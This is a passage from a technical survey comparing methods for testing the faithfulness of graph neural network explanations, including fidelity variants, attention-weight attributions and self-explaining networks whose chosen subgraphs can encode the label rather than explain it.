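Robust Fidelity corrected the scores for the GCN, while the ordinary scores already worked fairly well for the GIN on MUTAG. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, both the ordinary and robust scores ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly in node classification, but it classified 97% of the Tree-Grid test nodes correctly, more than the GCN. Perhaps the GIN did not rely on the planted grids, but the experiment cannot test this because it treats those grids as the faithful explanation.

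The correlation also depends on the share removed. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for Robust Fid+ changed sign once the share exceeded 20%. The repeated predictions also increased the time needed to score the planted answers for the GCN on MUTAG from 57 to 302 seconds.

Removing only a few edges can miss those that matter only jointly. The molecule with two interchangeable nitro groups is an example, if we assume that losing one bond disables a group. An explanation containing all four nitrogen–oxygen bonds has a Fid+ of 1 in the accuracy version. Under Robust Fidelity, each group has a 0.19 probability of losing at least one bond, but the probability that both groups do is only 0.036. Robust Fid+ is therefore also 0.036, barely above the score of an irrelevant explanation.

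The same arithmetic affects Fid−. If an explanation contains neither nitro group, the test still keeps 90% of the bonds outside it, so the prediction survives 96.4% of the time. Robust Fid− is then 0.036, which is close to a perfect score even though the explanation contains none of the evidence. Robust Fidelity can likewise fail to reject explanations known to be unfaithful.

### Retraining after the top edges are gone

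Instead of keeping the graphs familiar, a tester can let the network get used to the reduced ones. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for images under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". GInX-Eval, by Amara and colleagues, adapts it to graphs:

1. Run the explainer on every training and test graph.
2. Remove the top 10% of the ranked edges from all of them.
3. Continue training the original network on the reduced training graphs.
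4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

The GInX score at each level is one minus the test accuracy, so a high score means that the removed edges were informative. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\big).$$

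If accuracy falls by 0.3 in the first step, this adds 0.3 to EdgeRank. The same fall between 50% and 60% adds only 0.15.

On BA-HouseGrid, the extra training had the intended effect. When edges were removed with the planted ones first, accuracy dropped sharply once those were gone. When edges were removed in a random order, accuracy started to fall after 20% were gone, and in the inverse order it stayed the same. Without the extra training, accuracy fell with all three orders.

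Amara and colleagues then compared explainers on six datasets, using GIN and, on the real-world datasets, GAT. They concluded that PGExplainer, the gradient-based methods Integrated Gradients and GradCAM, and several others were no better than random selection, whereas GNNExplainer and GSAT were competitive with the planted answers. But on every dataset with a planted answer except Benzene, removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the planted answer, so a tie with random selection there is weak evidence against an explainer.

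The main objection to retraining is that it measures what the data contain, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose that nitro groups in a dataset always occur with a certain ring, and the original network uses only the nitro groups. After a tester removes them, the retrained network can learn to recognise the ring instead. Accuracy stays high, so the nitro groups seem uninformative, although the original predictions depended entirely on them. Amara and colleagues acknowledge a related effect, in which accuracy may not fall until all the correlated edges have been removed.

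The pattern of removal can also reveal the label to the retrained network. If an explainer selects nitro groups in mutagenic molecules and ring bonds in harmless ones, the retrained network can learn that a broken ring means "harmless". The explainer would then get a low GInX score because it selects different structures in each class.

The result also depends on how the tester removes the edges. Deleting them lowered accuracy by tenths, while setting their weights to zero lowered it only by hundredths, because the network could still learn from the structure that remained. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for checking planted answers and other measures, not for routine use, because each explainer needs its own training runs.

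### Fine-tuning once on random gaps

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) propose a third method, *F-Fidelity*, which combines removing a small part of the input with extra training. They criticise Robust Fidelity because a network may be unreliable even after a small change, and because a fixed share of a large explanation can still be a large part of the input. When they blanked 5% of the pixels at random, the accuracy of one of their image classifiers fell from 73.2% to 56.7%. At 10%, it fell to 41.8%.

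F-Fidelity works as follows:

1. Copy the network and fine-tune the copy on training inputs with up to 10% of their elements masked at random.
2. Take the explanation and randomly remove half of it, but never more than 10% of the whole input.
3. Record whether the copy still gives the correct label, and average over 50 draws.
4. For the counterpart of Fid−, remove elements from outside the explanation under the same limit.

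If $n$ is the size of the input, $s$ the size of the explanation and $\beta$ the limit used in fine-tuning, the share removed from the explanation is

$$\alpha^+ = \min\Big(0.5,\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big).$$

In a molecule with 30 bonds, an explanation of four bonds would lose two, and an explanation of ten would lose three instead of five. The random masks do not depend on any explainer, so they cannot reveal the label as retraining can. One fine-tuned copy of the model can also be used to test every explainer. Comparing two explainers on a set of small images took 4,026 seconds with this method and 7,378 seconds with ROAR.

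Removing a larger share of the explanation also reduces the problem with joint evidence. If the explanation contains two interchangeable nitro groups with four bonds in total, removing two bonds at random breaks both groups in two thirds of the draws, compared with 3.6% under Robust Fidelity.

Zheng and colleagues tested the score by adding increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, assuming that noisier versions are worse. The table shows how closely each method's version of Fid+ matched that order, where −1 is a perfect match. The first three rows are for an image classifier, and each uses a different method to produce the original explanation. The last row is for a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences.

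| Original explanation | Plain Fid+ | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Images, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Images, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Sentences, Integrated Gradients | −1.00 | not tested | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity was the only method with the right sign in every row, though it matched the assumed order only weakly for LayerCAM. The sentence model lost little accuracy when words were missing, and plain Fid+ worked perfectly on it. The assumed order is right only if the original explanation was good, so a disagreement could also mean that GradCAM's explanation was poor. None of the experiments used graphs, where removing one edge can disconnect whole regions, so the evidence for F-Fidelity may not carry over to them.

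F-Fidelity may also help in deciding how many edges to show. Zheng and colleagues proved that, for an ideal ranking in which the most important elements form a distinct group, the score rises until the explanation includes the whole group and eventually falls as the explanation takes in less important elements. On images of coloured digits, they used curves of score against explanation size to estimate how much of the picture the digit occupied. With real data, the curve changes more gradually.

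The objection to fine-tuning is that it changes the model being tested. The image classifier's copy kept its accuracy, at 73.1% on complete images and 73.0% with 10% of the pixels blanked. But a second image model's accuracy on complete images fell from 50.3% to 46.9%, and the accuracy of a model that detects mechanical faults rose from 82.2% to 86.4%. Zheng and colleagues also found that the more they masked during fine-tuning, the less often the copy agreed with the original. If a network relies on a single bond, fine-tuning on incomplete molecules could teach it to use other evidence as well. An explanation that correctly identifies that bond for the original network would then score low on the copy.

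### Replacing messages with noise

Even when the selected edges are correct, the way a test weakens the other edges can produce values inside the network unlike those that occurred in training. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, attribute part of this problem to edge masks, which shrink messages as well as removing information, so the next layer starts from the shrunken result. They call this scale drift. For example, if two messages have equal length and a mask halves one of them, their average squared length falls to 0.625 of its original value. If the same happens in three successive layers, it falls to 0.244.

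Their alternative is noise corruption, which mixes the message $m$ with a random vector $\varepsilon$ of the same length:

$$m' = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon.$$

The message is intact at $\rho = 1$ and pure noise at $\rho = 0$. Because $\varepsilon$ points in a random direction, $m'$ has the same average squared length as $m$ for every $\rho$.

In the running example, each message is a single number, so the noise can only keep or reverse its sign. Replacing b's message with noise gives 3 or −3, which makes the target logit 0.739 or −0.754. The average is −0.007, the same as with message suppression. Noise and suppression give different averages only when later layers apply nonlinear functions, as almost all real networks do.

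NICE itself is an explainer. It searches for the smallest amount of restoration that reliably preserves the prediction under noise, then calculates how much each edge contributes to that result. On eight molecular tasks with a GIN, it had a higher AUC for finding the planted edges than every competing method. The margin was small on the mutagenicity task, where NICE scored 87.1 and PGExplainer scored 85.6.

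Luo and colleagues also compared masking and noise, using either planted answers or random scores to decide which messages to weaken. The table shows how far the graph's vector moved and how much support the prediction lost on two tasks about rings in molecules.

| Task and scores | Vector, masking | Vector, noise | Prediction, masking | Prediction, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count, planted | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
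| Rings-Count, random | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max, planted | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max, random | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Noise disturbs the network much less, which Luo and colleagues consider an advantage. But a test of explanations also has to separate good ones from bad ones, and noise hardly did so. On Rings-Max, the prediction lost slightly less support with random scores than with the planted answer, while masking showed a difference in the expected direction. Noise also keeps messages at a normal length, but their content can still be unlike anything the network produced in training.

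### Masked atoms that still carry information

Tests on molecules often hide an atom by setting its features to zero, but Bajaj and colleagues objected that the atom can still pass messages. In *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (AAAI 2026), Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues measured how much information gets through.

One test used pairs of molecules that share a substructure but have very different predicted solubilities, and masked everything the two did not share. If the masking hid those parts completely, a network would make the same prediction for both molecules. When the unshared part was attached at a single point, a GIN's predictions for the two molecules differed by 2.81 on average before masking and still by 2.08 after the features were set to zero. The pattern of bonds evidently still carried much of the information that the masking should have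 hidden.

Their counterfactual masking replaces the atoms instead:

1. An explainer selects the important atoms.
2. The tester cuts out the fragments they form and notes where each was attached.
3. A generator fills each gap with several chemically plausible fragments.
4. The tester compares the original prediction with the average over the new molecules.

The difference in the solubility test fell to 1.68 with CReM, a generator that draws on fragments from a chemical database, and to 1.81 with DiffLinker, which builds new fragments atom by atom. CReM gave valid molecules for 88% of the pairs, and DiffLinker for 67%.

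The masking method changed how reliable the explainers appeared. Janisiów and colleagues masked the atoms that an explainer ranked highest and counted how often the prediction moved in the expected direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For a network predicting whether a molecule inhibits the liver enzyme CYP2D6, Integrated Gradients scored 76% with zeroed features and 52% with CReM. GradCAM's score fell from 84% to 71%.

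Leaked information may have inflated the higher figures, as Janisiów and colleagues suggest, but the two methods also measure different things. Zeroing a fragment tests how the prediction changes without its features, while counterfactual masking replaces the fragment with a typical alternative, which may push the prediction in the same direction as the original. The researchers discarded molecules in which an explainer rated the new atoms as more influential than the old ones, so the explainers could affect which molecules were counted. The results also depend on the generator. With DiffLinker, no explainer exceeded 59% on any of the five datasets.

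### What a tester should report

With any of these methods, a tester should also report the network's accuracy after removing the same number of edges at random as a control, because *GInX-Eval* and *F-Fidelity* both show that accuracy can collapse for reasons unrelated to an explanation. Scores are easier to interpret as an improvement over that random selection. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) reports scores this way, removing 10% of the edges, and finds that only a few of the graph models it compares have gradient-based edge scores that consistently beat random ones.

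Besides the operation and output measure that Di Mauro and colleagues ask for, tests designed for unfamiliar graphs require some further details:

- **Amount removed.** Give the share of the explanation and of the whole graph, any upper limit, and the number of random draws. Reporting light and complete removal side by side can reveal evidence that matters only jointly.
- **Changes to the network.** After fine-tuning or retraining, give the accuracy on complete graphs and the share of predictions on which the new network agrees with the original.
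- **Replacements.** Name the noise or generator that filled the gaps, and give the share of graphs for which it produced a valid result.
- **Remaining structure.** Say whether masked nodes and edges stayed in the graph, where the network could still use them.

An explanation may beat random selection under complete removal but not under light removal, or on a retrained network but not on the original. In such cases, the tester should report both results, not only the better one.

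## What experiments show about attention weights

In experiments, the faithfulness of attention weights as explanations has ranged from no better than random to nearly perfect. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies differ in which networks they explain, how they turn the weights into scores, and how they alter the graph during the test.

### An early comparison with other methods

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared attention weights with six other methods on tasks with known answers. In four tasks, the network decided whether a molecule contained a certain chemical group or combination of groups, such as a fluoride and a carbonyl. The others were predicting a measure of solubility and classifying nodes in artificial graphs such as BA-Shapes. Each method had to identify the atoms or nodes that determine the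 answer, and random scores served as the control.

To score each atom, the researchers averaged a GAT's attention weights over its layers and split each edge's weight equally between its two atoms. This conversion loses information because the weights on the edges entering an atom sum to one, so they add the same 0.5 to every atom's score. Scores can differ only through the atoms' outgoing edges, whose weights tend to be large when the neighbouring atoms have few other bonds.

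Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues report that attention "performed poorly". The most accurate methods were Integrated Gradients and class activation mapping (CAM), which multiplies each node's final vector by the output weights of the class. Unlike an attention weight, a CAM score therefore depends on what the node's vector contains and on the class the user asks about. Most of the other methods also did worse on GAT than on the other networks, so the weights may not have been the only problem. They also tried only one way of converting attention into an attribution, and they note that a better one might exist.

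They also tested what they call faithfulness, using the word in an unusual sense. They shuffled a growing share of the training labels, which made the networks worse, and checked whether the explanations moved away from the known answer at the same rate as the networks declined. A method that marks the benzene ring even when the network has learned nothing would fail this test. In a second experiment, they made one chemical group appear increasingly often with another, so that the network learned to look for both, and checked whether the explanation began to include the second group. CAM did well in both experiments.

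### GAtt and AvgAtt on seven datasets

Shin and colleagues compared two ways of converting attention weights into edge attributions. GAtt multiplies the weights along the paths to the target node, while AvgAtt takes their plain average over layers. They used four citation networks and three networks of university web pages, in which links often join pages of different classes. For 100 target nodes in each dataset, they set the attention score of one edge at a time to zero and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table shows the linear correlation between this fall and the edge's attribution for two-layer models with one attention head.

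| Dataset | GAT, GAtt | GAT, AvgAtt | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, AvgAtt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Random scores had correlations between −0.08 and 0.06. On the original GAT, GAtt did far better than AvgAtt on every dataset. On GATv2, it still did better than AvgAtt but explained very little of the variation. GAtt's correlations on three-layer GATv2 models ranged from 0.03 to 0.17, and random scores did slightly better than GAtt on Wisconsin. The paper's conclusion that attention networks are "indeed highly explainable" is therefore supported mainly by the results on the original GAT.

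Shin and colleagues consider another measure the most important in practice, the AUROC for identifying edges whose alteration changes the predicted class. The results for GATv2 look much stronger on this measure, with GAtt scoring between 0.73 and 1.00 for two-layer networks. These scores are compatible with the weaker correlations because the AUROC requires only that the few decisive edges rank above the rest, while the correlation also depends on the size of each edge's effect. In some cases there may have been very few decisive edges. Random scores should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but they had 0.13 on Pubmed with GATv2, which would be unlikely if there were many decisive edges.

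Even for GAT, a high linear correlation does not make the whole ranking reliable. On ogbn-arxiv, the linear correlation was 0.78 but the rank correlation was only 0.26. A few edges with high scores and large effects can produce this pattern. In that case, a user could trust the edges at the top of the list more than the order of those below.

Extra heads weakened the results in some networks. With eight heads instead of one, GAtt's correlation for a three-layer GAT fell from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed and from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora, but for a two-layer GAT on Cora it stayed at 0.85. When the researchers kept only one head per layer from a three-layer GAT with four heads, the choice of heads made little difference.

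### Why the results for GATv2 are weaker

Shin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two networks to GAT's static attention, which ranks shared neighbours in the same order at every node. They believe this makes GAT's weights more predictive of the output. If they are right, the fixed ranking helps the weights pass the test even though it prevents them from reflecting what matters to a particular node.

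The test itself may also contribute. GAT applies LeakyReLU last, which shrinks negative scores, whereas GATv2 can produce strongly negative ones. Suppose the raw values for three neighbours are −3, −4 and −8. GATv2 could use these directly as scores, while GAT would turn them into −0.6, −0.8 and −1.6. Setting the third score to zero raises that edge's weight from 0.17 to 0.50 in GAT, but from 0.005 to 0.94 in GATv2, where the least important edge becomes the dominant one. If the prediction then changed a lot, the test would penalise an attribution that had correctly ranked the edge last. Whether this happened depends on the range of the scores in the trained networks.

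SuperGAT, a third attention network whose scores use a product of the two nodes' vectors, gave results closer to GATv2's. On Cora, GAtt's linear correlations for SuperGAT's two versions were between 0.12 and 0.17, and the AUROC for changed predictions was at least 0.98. Strong correlations therefore appeared in only one of the three architectures.

### A test that uses the same scores as the explanation

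The test also favours attention-based attributions because it changes the scores from which GAtt is computed. In the running example, zeroing the scores of a, b and c changes the target logit by 0.900, 0.422 and 0.028, ignoring signs. These changes have a correlation of 0.98 with the attention weights. Suppressing the messages instead changes the logit by 0.068, 0.746 and 0.075, and the correlation with the same weights falls to −0.24.

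The overlap is larger with more layers because the later attention weights scale both the GAtt score and the effect of a change in the first layer.

This does not guarantee a good result, because Shin and colleagues used the signed fall in confidence, and zeroing a's score in the example raises the logit. With signs included, the correlation for the example is −0.84. The high correlations for GAT therefore suggest that messages with large weights usually supported the predicted class. They do not show that GAtt would do equally well if a tester deleted the edges or suppressed their messages.

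### Planted answers and the ablation

Shin and colleagues also checked whether the scores identify the planted edges in BA-Shapes and Infection. The table gives the AUROC for three-layer networks. FastDnX explains a simpler network trained to imitate the original.

| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | Infection, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.863 |
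| AvgAtt | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Simple gradient | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.963 | 0.771 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.623 | 0.947 | 0.523 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.717 | 0.500 | 0.818 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.992 | 0.506 |
| Random | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.498 | 0.500 |

GAtt did best on Infection with both networks and came close to the best method on BA-Shapes. On Infection, its explanations were more accurate for GAT than for GATv2 (AUROC 0.998 versus 0.863), even though GAT classified fewer test nodes correctly (92.7% versus 99.9%). Attention weights therefore do not necessarily reveal the evidence a network uses, even when the network has learned the task almost perfectly.

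BA-Shapes is less informative because personalised PageRank, which ignores the trained network, does well on the common artificial benchmarks. In the examples that Shin and colleagues visualised, GAtt strongly emphasised the edges of a house closest to the target, although the planted answer includes every edge of the house.

An ablation removed one part of GAtt at a time. The first variant sums an edge's weights over all its appearances in the computation tree, without multiplying by the later weights. The second keeps the multiplication but averages over the appearances instead of summing. The table gives the correlation with the fall in confidence for GAT.

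| Dataset and layers | GAtt | Without later weights | Averaged over appearances | AvgAtt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.811 | 0.177 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.862 | 0.639 | 0.690 | 0.097 |
| Citeseer, 2 | 0.852 | 0.806 | 0.476 | 0.310 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 0.871 | 0.667 | 0.820 | 0.211 |
| Pubmed, 2 | 0.881 | 0.768 | 0.592 | 0.165 |
| Pubmed, 3 | 0.849 | 0.420 | 0.830 | 0.059 |

Both parts help, and the later weights usually matter more in deeper networks. But even the variant without the later weights does far better than AvgAtt, because it counts an edge only where it can influence the target. Much of GAtt's advantage therefore comes from the structure of the graph. Computing GAtt with equal weights at every node would be a useful further control. If the correlation stayed high, the learned weights would add little information beyond the edge's position.

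In graph classification, GAtt's advantage varied by dataset. For a three-layer GAT on MUTAG, GAtt's AUROC for changed predictions was 0.87, compared with 0.47 for AvgAtt and 0.49 for random scores. On HIN, a set of hospital contact networks in which the task is to tell doctors from nurses, the AUROC was 0.60 for GAtt, 0.57 for AvgAtt and 0.49 for random scores.

### Training a network to concentrate its attention

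Another approach is to change the weights themselves. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) trained simulated teams of three, four or five agents that communicate through a single GATv2 layer. In one task, the agents must reach their goals without colliding, although none can see the others. In another, they move through a narrow corridor in formation, and in the third, they search for a landmark. An explanation should identify whose messages influenced an agent's action.

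They added the entropy of the attention weights to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\, H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i.$$

Entropy is highest when all weights are equal, so the penalty pushes each agent to concentrate on a few others. With three neighbours, the entropy is 1.10 for equal weights, 0.80 for the weights in the running example, and 0.11 for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

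Without the penalty, GNNExplainer generally had the best difference between Fid+ and Fid−, followed by the raw attention weights and then GraphMask. With the penalty, the attention weights did best on both this difference and a measure of unfaithfulness that compares the network's output on the full graph with its output on the explanation alone. Without the penalty, attention was slightly better than GNNExplainer on unfaithfulness in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly worse in the other four. The penalty had mixed effects on GNNExplainer's scores.

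Part of this improvement comes from how the test is calculated. The explanation is a soft mask whose values are the attention weights. If the mask multiplies the messages, as in PyTorch Geometric, an edge with weight $\alpha$ passes $\alpha^2$ of its message when the tester keeps the explanation and $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ when the tester removes it. With a weight of 0.5, both are 0.25, so keeping the explanation has the same effect as removing it. With a weight of 0.98, they are 0.96 and 0.02. Concentrated weights would therefore get better fidelity scores even if the ranking of edges stayed the same.

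In a one-layer network, if one edge has nearly all the attention weight, the other messages can contribute little unless they are very large, so the weights come much closer to showing which messages the layer used. This argument is weaker for a deeper network, because the vector of the neighbour on that edge would already contain information from other nodes.

Kailas and colleagues found that adding the penalty caused little overall loss in performance, although individual results varied. With five agents, the success rate in the first task rose from 80% to 90%. With four agents in the corridor, the success rate rose from 69% to 100%, but the share of runs without collisions between agents fell from 58% to 32%. When they tested the first task on teams larger than those used in training, attention no longer ranked first consistently, and GNNExplainer sometimes ranked above it. Training with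 the penalty also produces a different network, so the improved explanations do not apply to a network trained without it.

### Removing the regions with the most attention

The clearest positive result from removing parts of the input comes from a study of photographs. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans, 2026) classifies images by how their elements are arranged, for example in a curve or with a single centred shape. The model divides each image into seven regions, which are the nodes of a graph attention network. A region's importance is the sum of the attention weights on its outgoing edges.

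The researchers removed regions by setting their vectors to zero and measured how far the probability of the predicted categories fell. On about 9,600 test images, removing the most important region first lowered the probability by 0.180, compared with 0.037 for a random region. Over the whole test, the area between the curves was 0.145 for highest-first and random removal, and 0.104 for random and lowest-first removal. Keeping only the top three regions gave an F1 score of 73.8%, compared with 36.9% for the bottom three and 80.4% for all seven.

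This test changes the network's input instead of its attention scores, so it avoids the main weakness of the score-zeroing experiments, but it is worse at isolating the effect of the attention layer. The model sends each region's vector to the classifier both directly and through the graph, and zeroing the vector removes both contributions. Regions with high attention may also be larger or contain the main object, which would make them important to almost any classifier. Comparing the attention-based order with one based on region size would help separate these explanations.

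The result also depends on what the network learned to predict. When Behrad and colleagues trained the model to give paintings a single composition score, the attention weights became nearly uniform. The same happened with photographs when they added a large image model and trained it together with the graph network. In both cases, the model could apparently rely on other information, such as colour, and the order of the weights would mean little.

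### Stability under small changes

A user may also want an explanation to stay the same when the graph changes slightly. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, showed that small additions to a graph can change both a GAT's top-ranked neighbours and its predictions. They proposed replacing the attention weights $w$ with new weights $\tilde w$ that they call Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation, or FGAI. These must meet four conditions:

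1. The neighbours with the $k$ largest weights are mostly the same as under the original attention.
2. Those top neighbours stay mostly the same after a small disturbance.
3. The network's output is close to the original output.
4. The output also stays close after a small disturbance.

The condition on the output is necessary because weights can keep their order while the output changes. In an example from Hu and colleagues, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049. With the running example's message values, this change would lower the target logit from 0.75 to 0.19.

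Training combines the conditions in one objective:

$$\min_{\tilde w}\; D\big(y(\tilde w), y(w)\big) + \lambda_1 L_{k_1}(w,\tilde w) + \lambda_2 \max_{\|\delta\|\le R} D\big(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w+\delta)\big) + \lambda_3 \max_{\|\rho\|\le R} L_{k_2}(\tilde w,\tilde w+\rho).$$

Here $y$ is the network's output, and $D$ measures the distance between two outputs. The overlap between two sets of top neighbours does not change smoothly, so $L_k$ replaces it with the average difference between the weights of those neighbours. The inner maximisations search for the most harmful disturbances $\delta$ and $\rho$ up to size $R$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand them. The disturbances apply directly to the attention weights, on the reasoning that any change to the graph eventually alters the weights. Because the graph itself is not disturbed, the conditions do not directly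 guarantee stability when someone adds a node or an edge.

In the experiments, the researchers changed the graph by adding edges and neighbours to a small number of nodes. The table shows the results for GAT on Amazon-Photo, a network of products. The change in attention is a distance between the attention weights before and after the graph was changed, divided by the number of edges. Layer normalisation and adversarial training are general methods for making neural networks more robust.

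| Version of GAT | Change in attention ($\times 10^{-7}$) | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.67 | 0.821 | 0.236 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.45 | 0.443 | 0.439 |
| Adversarial training | 1.46 | 0.845 | 0.823 |
| FGAI | 1.38 | 0.867 | 0.864 |

FGAI reduced the change in attention by a factor of about five and kept its accuracy. Adversarial training did almost as well on both. Layer normalisation made the weights almost as stable, but the network classified fewer than half of the nodes correctly. On ogbn-arxiv, the change in attention was nearly the same for the original GAT (0.43) and FGAI (0.39), although the original's F1 score fell from 0.681 to 0.072 and FGAI's stayed at 0.676. Attention weights can therefore be stable on average even when most predictions change.

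Hu and colleagues also removed up to half of the edges in order of attention weight and measured the share of correctly classified nodes that stayed correct. On the unchanged Amazon-Photo graph, removing another 10% of the edges lowered this share for GAT by about 13 percentage points on average when the edges with the largest weights were removed first, and by about 4 points when those with the smallest were. The drops for FGAI were similar, at 12 and 3 points, so FGAI did not clearly improve the weights on ordinary graphs.

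The number of neighbours may explain some of the difference between the two removal orders. When the edges with the largest weights are removed first, a node with one neighbour loses it early, while a node with hundreds of neighbours can lose several low-weight edges without much effect. This pattern could appear even in a network that gives all of a node's neighbours equal weight.

After the attack, removing low-weight edges from the original GAT improved its predictions. Hu and colleagues regard this as a complete loss of interpretability. Edges with small weights were affecting the predictions, so a small weight did not mean that an edge was unimportant. FGAI kept the expected pattern, in which predictions worsen slowly when low-weight edges are removed first and quickly when high-weight edges are removed first.

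Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness. Equal weights change only when the number of neighbours changes, but they don't show which neighbour matters. FGAI also has to preserve the original top neighbours, so if those are misleading, as neighbour a is in the running example, a successful FGAI will make the misleading explanation more stable. A faithful explanation should also change when an added edge changes how the network reaches its prediction.

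An unstable explanation is a warning sign only if the network's behaviour has stayed the same. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues therefore tested stability by making 1,600 small changes to molecules that left both the predicted label and the correct explanation intact. On average, the accuracy of every method's explanations hardly changed. This included attention, whose explanations had been inaccurate to begin with.

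### Results by model, task and test

The table groups the main findings by test. AvgAtt appears separately because its results are much weaker than GAtt's on the same networks.

| Test | Model and task | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with known answer | GAT, molecules and artificial graphs | averaged weights | poor |
| Match with known answer | GAT and GATv2, BA-Shapes and Infection | GAtt | AUROC 0.86 to 1.00 |
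| Score-zeroing | two-layer GAT, node classification | GAtt | correlation 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Score-zeroing | two-layer GATv2, node classification | GAtt | correlation 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Score-zeroing | two-layer GAT and GATv2, node classification | AvgAtt | correlation −0.06 to 0.37 |
| Fidelity with a soft mask | one-layer GATv2, agent teams | raw weights | best method only after entropy training |
| Zeroing nodes | GAT, photographs | outgoing weights | better than random by an area of 0.145 |
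| Removing edges | GAT, Amazon-Photo | raw weights | high weights matter more, except after an attack |

The evidence is most consistent against AvgAtt, which did poorly in almost every comparison and takes only slightly less computation than GAtt. The evidence for GAtt is strongest on the original GAT, in a test that uses the same inputs as GAtt. On GATv2, GAtt can often find the edge that would change a prediction, but it does not reliably show how much each edge matters. Raw attention weights did well in the agent teams and on the photographs, where the graphs were small and the attention was concentrated or at least clearly uneven.

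None of these experiments tests GAtt by deleting edges or suppressing their messages. Running both tests on the same GAT and GATv2 networks, with equal attention weights as a control, would show how much of GAtt's success comes from the learned weights and how much from the choice of test.

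## Explanations that pass the tests without explaining the model

A self-explaining network selects a subgraph, which the user sees as the explanation, and makes its prediction from it. The prediction can depend on this subgraph even when the subgraph has nothing to do with why the graph has its label. Such explanations often score well on fidelity tests.

### A subgraph as a code for the label

The extractor, the part of the network that selects the subgraph, receives the whole graph, while the classifier receives only the selected subgraph. The extractor can therefore predict the label itself and pass it to the classifier through its choice of subgraph.

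Azzolin and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task called RBGV, after the colours red, blue, green and violet. Each graph contains randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node without edges. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones, and negative otherwise. Every graph has the same green and violet nodes, so they carry no information about the label. Yet this network classifies every graph correctly:

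| What the extractor finds | Node it selects | Prediction from that node |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many red nodes as blue | green | negative |
| More blue nodes than red | violet | positive |

For a graph with three red and five blue nodes, the explanation for the positive label is the violet node. The network compared the numbers of red and blue nodes, but the explanation leaves out this comparison. Another network could swap the roles of green and violet and be just as accurate, so the same node could explain opposite labels.

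### Why training can reward a code

Azzolin and colleagues proved that such a network can reach the lowest possible training loss, averaged over all the data, under the objectives of five self-explaining networks: GSAT, SMGNN, GMT-lin, LRI and CAL. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The graph fully determines its label, without randomness.
- Every graph contains the same marker nodes, one for each class.
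- The extractor gives each node either the highest score or a fixed baseline score, with nothing in between.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

The penalties meant to keep explanations concise favor the code. GSAT's default penalty adds $0.357\beta$ to the loss for selecting a single marker node and $1.783\beta$ for selecting a five-node house that determines the label. Both selections allow perfect predictions, so the marker gives the lower total loss. SMGNN also penalizes each selected node. CAL's loss can be equally low with either explanation.

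A second theorem relaxes the assumption that all graphs contain the same nodes, which is rarely true of real graphs. Each class can have its own collection of small subgraphs, as long as the collections do not overlap and every graph contains at least one subgraph from its class's collection. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the true evidence, selecting them gives a loss at least as low as selecting the evidence.

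This is still possible despite Miao and colleagues' proof that an ideal GSAT selects the subgraph that determines the label. The proof assumes that the subgraph and the label determine each other, and a code for the label would also meet that assumption.

The theorems show that these solutions exist but do not show that training will find them. People who control a network's training can also produce such explanations deliberately, usually with little loss of accuracy.

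### How EST looks for missing evidence

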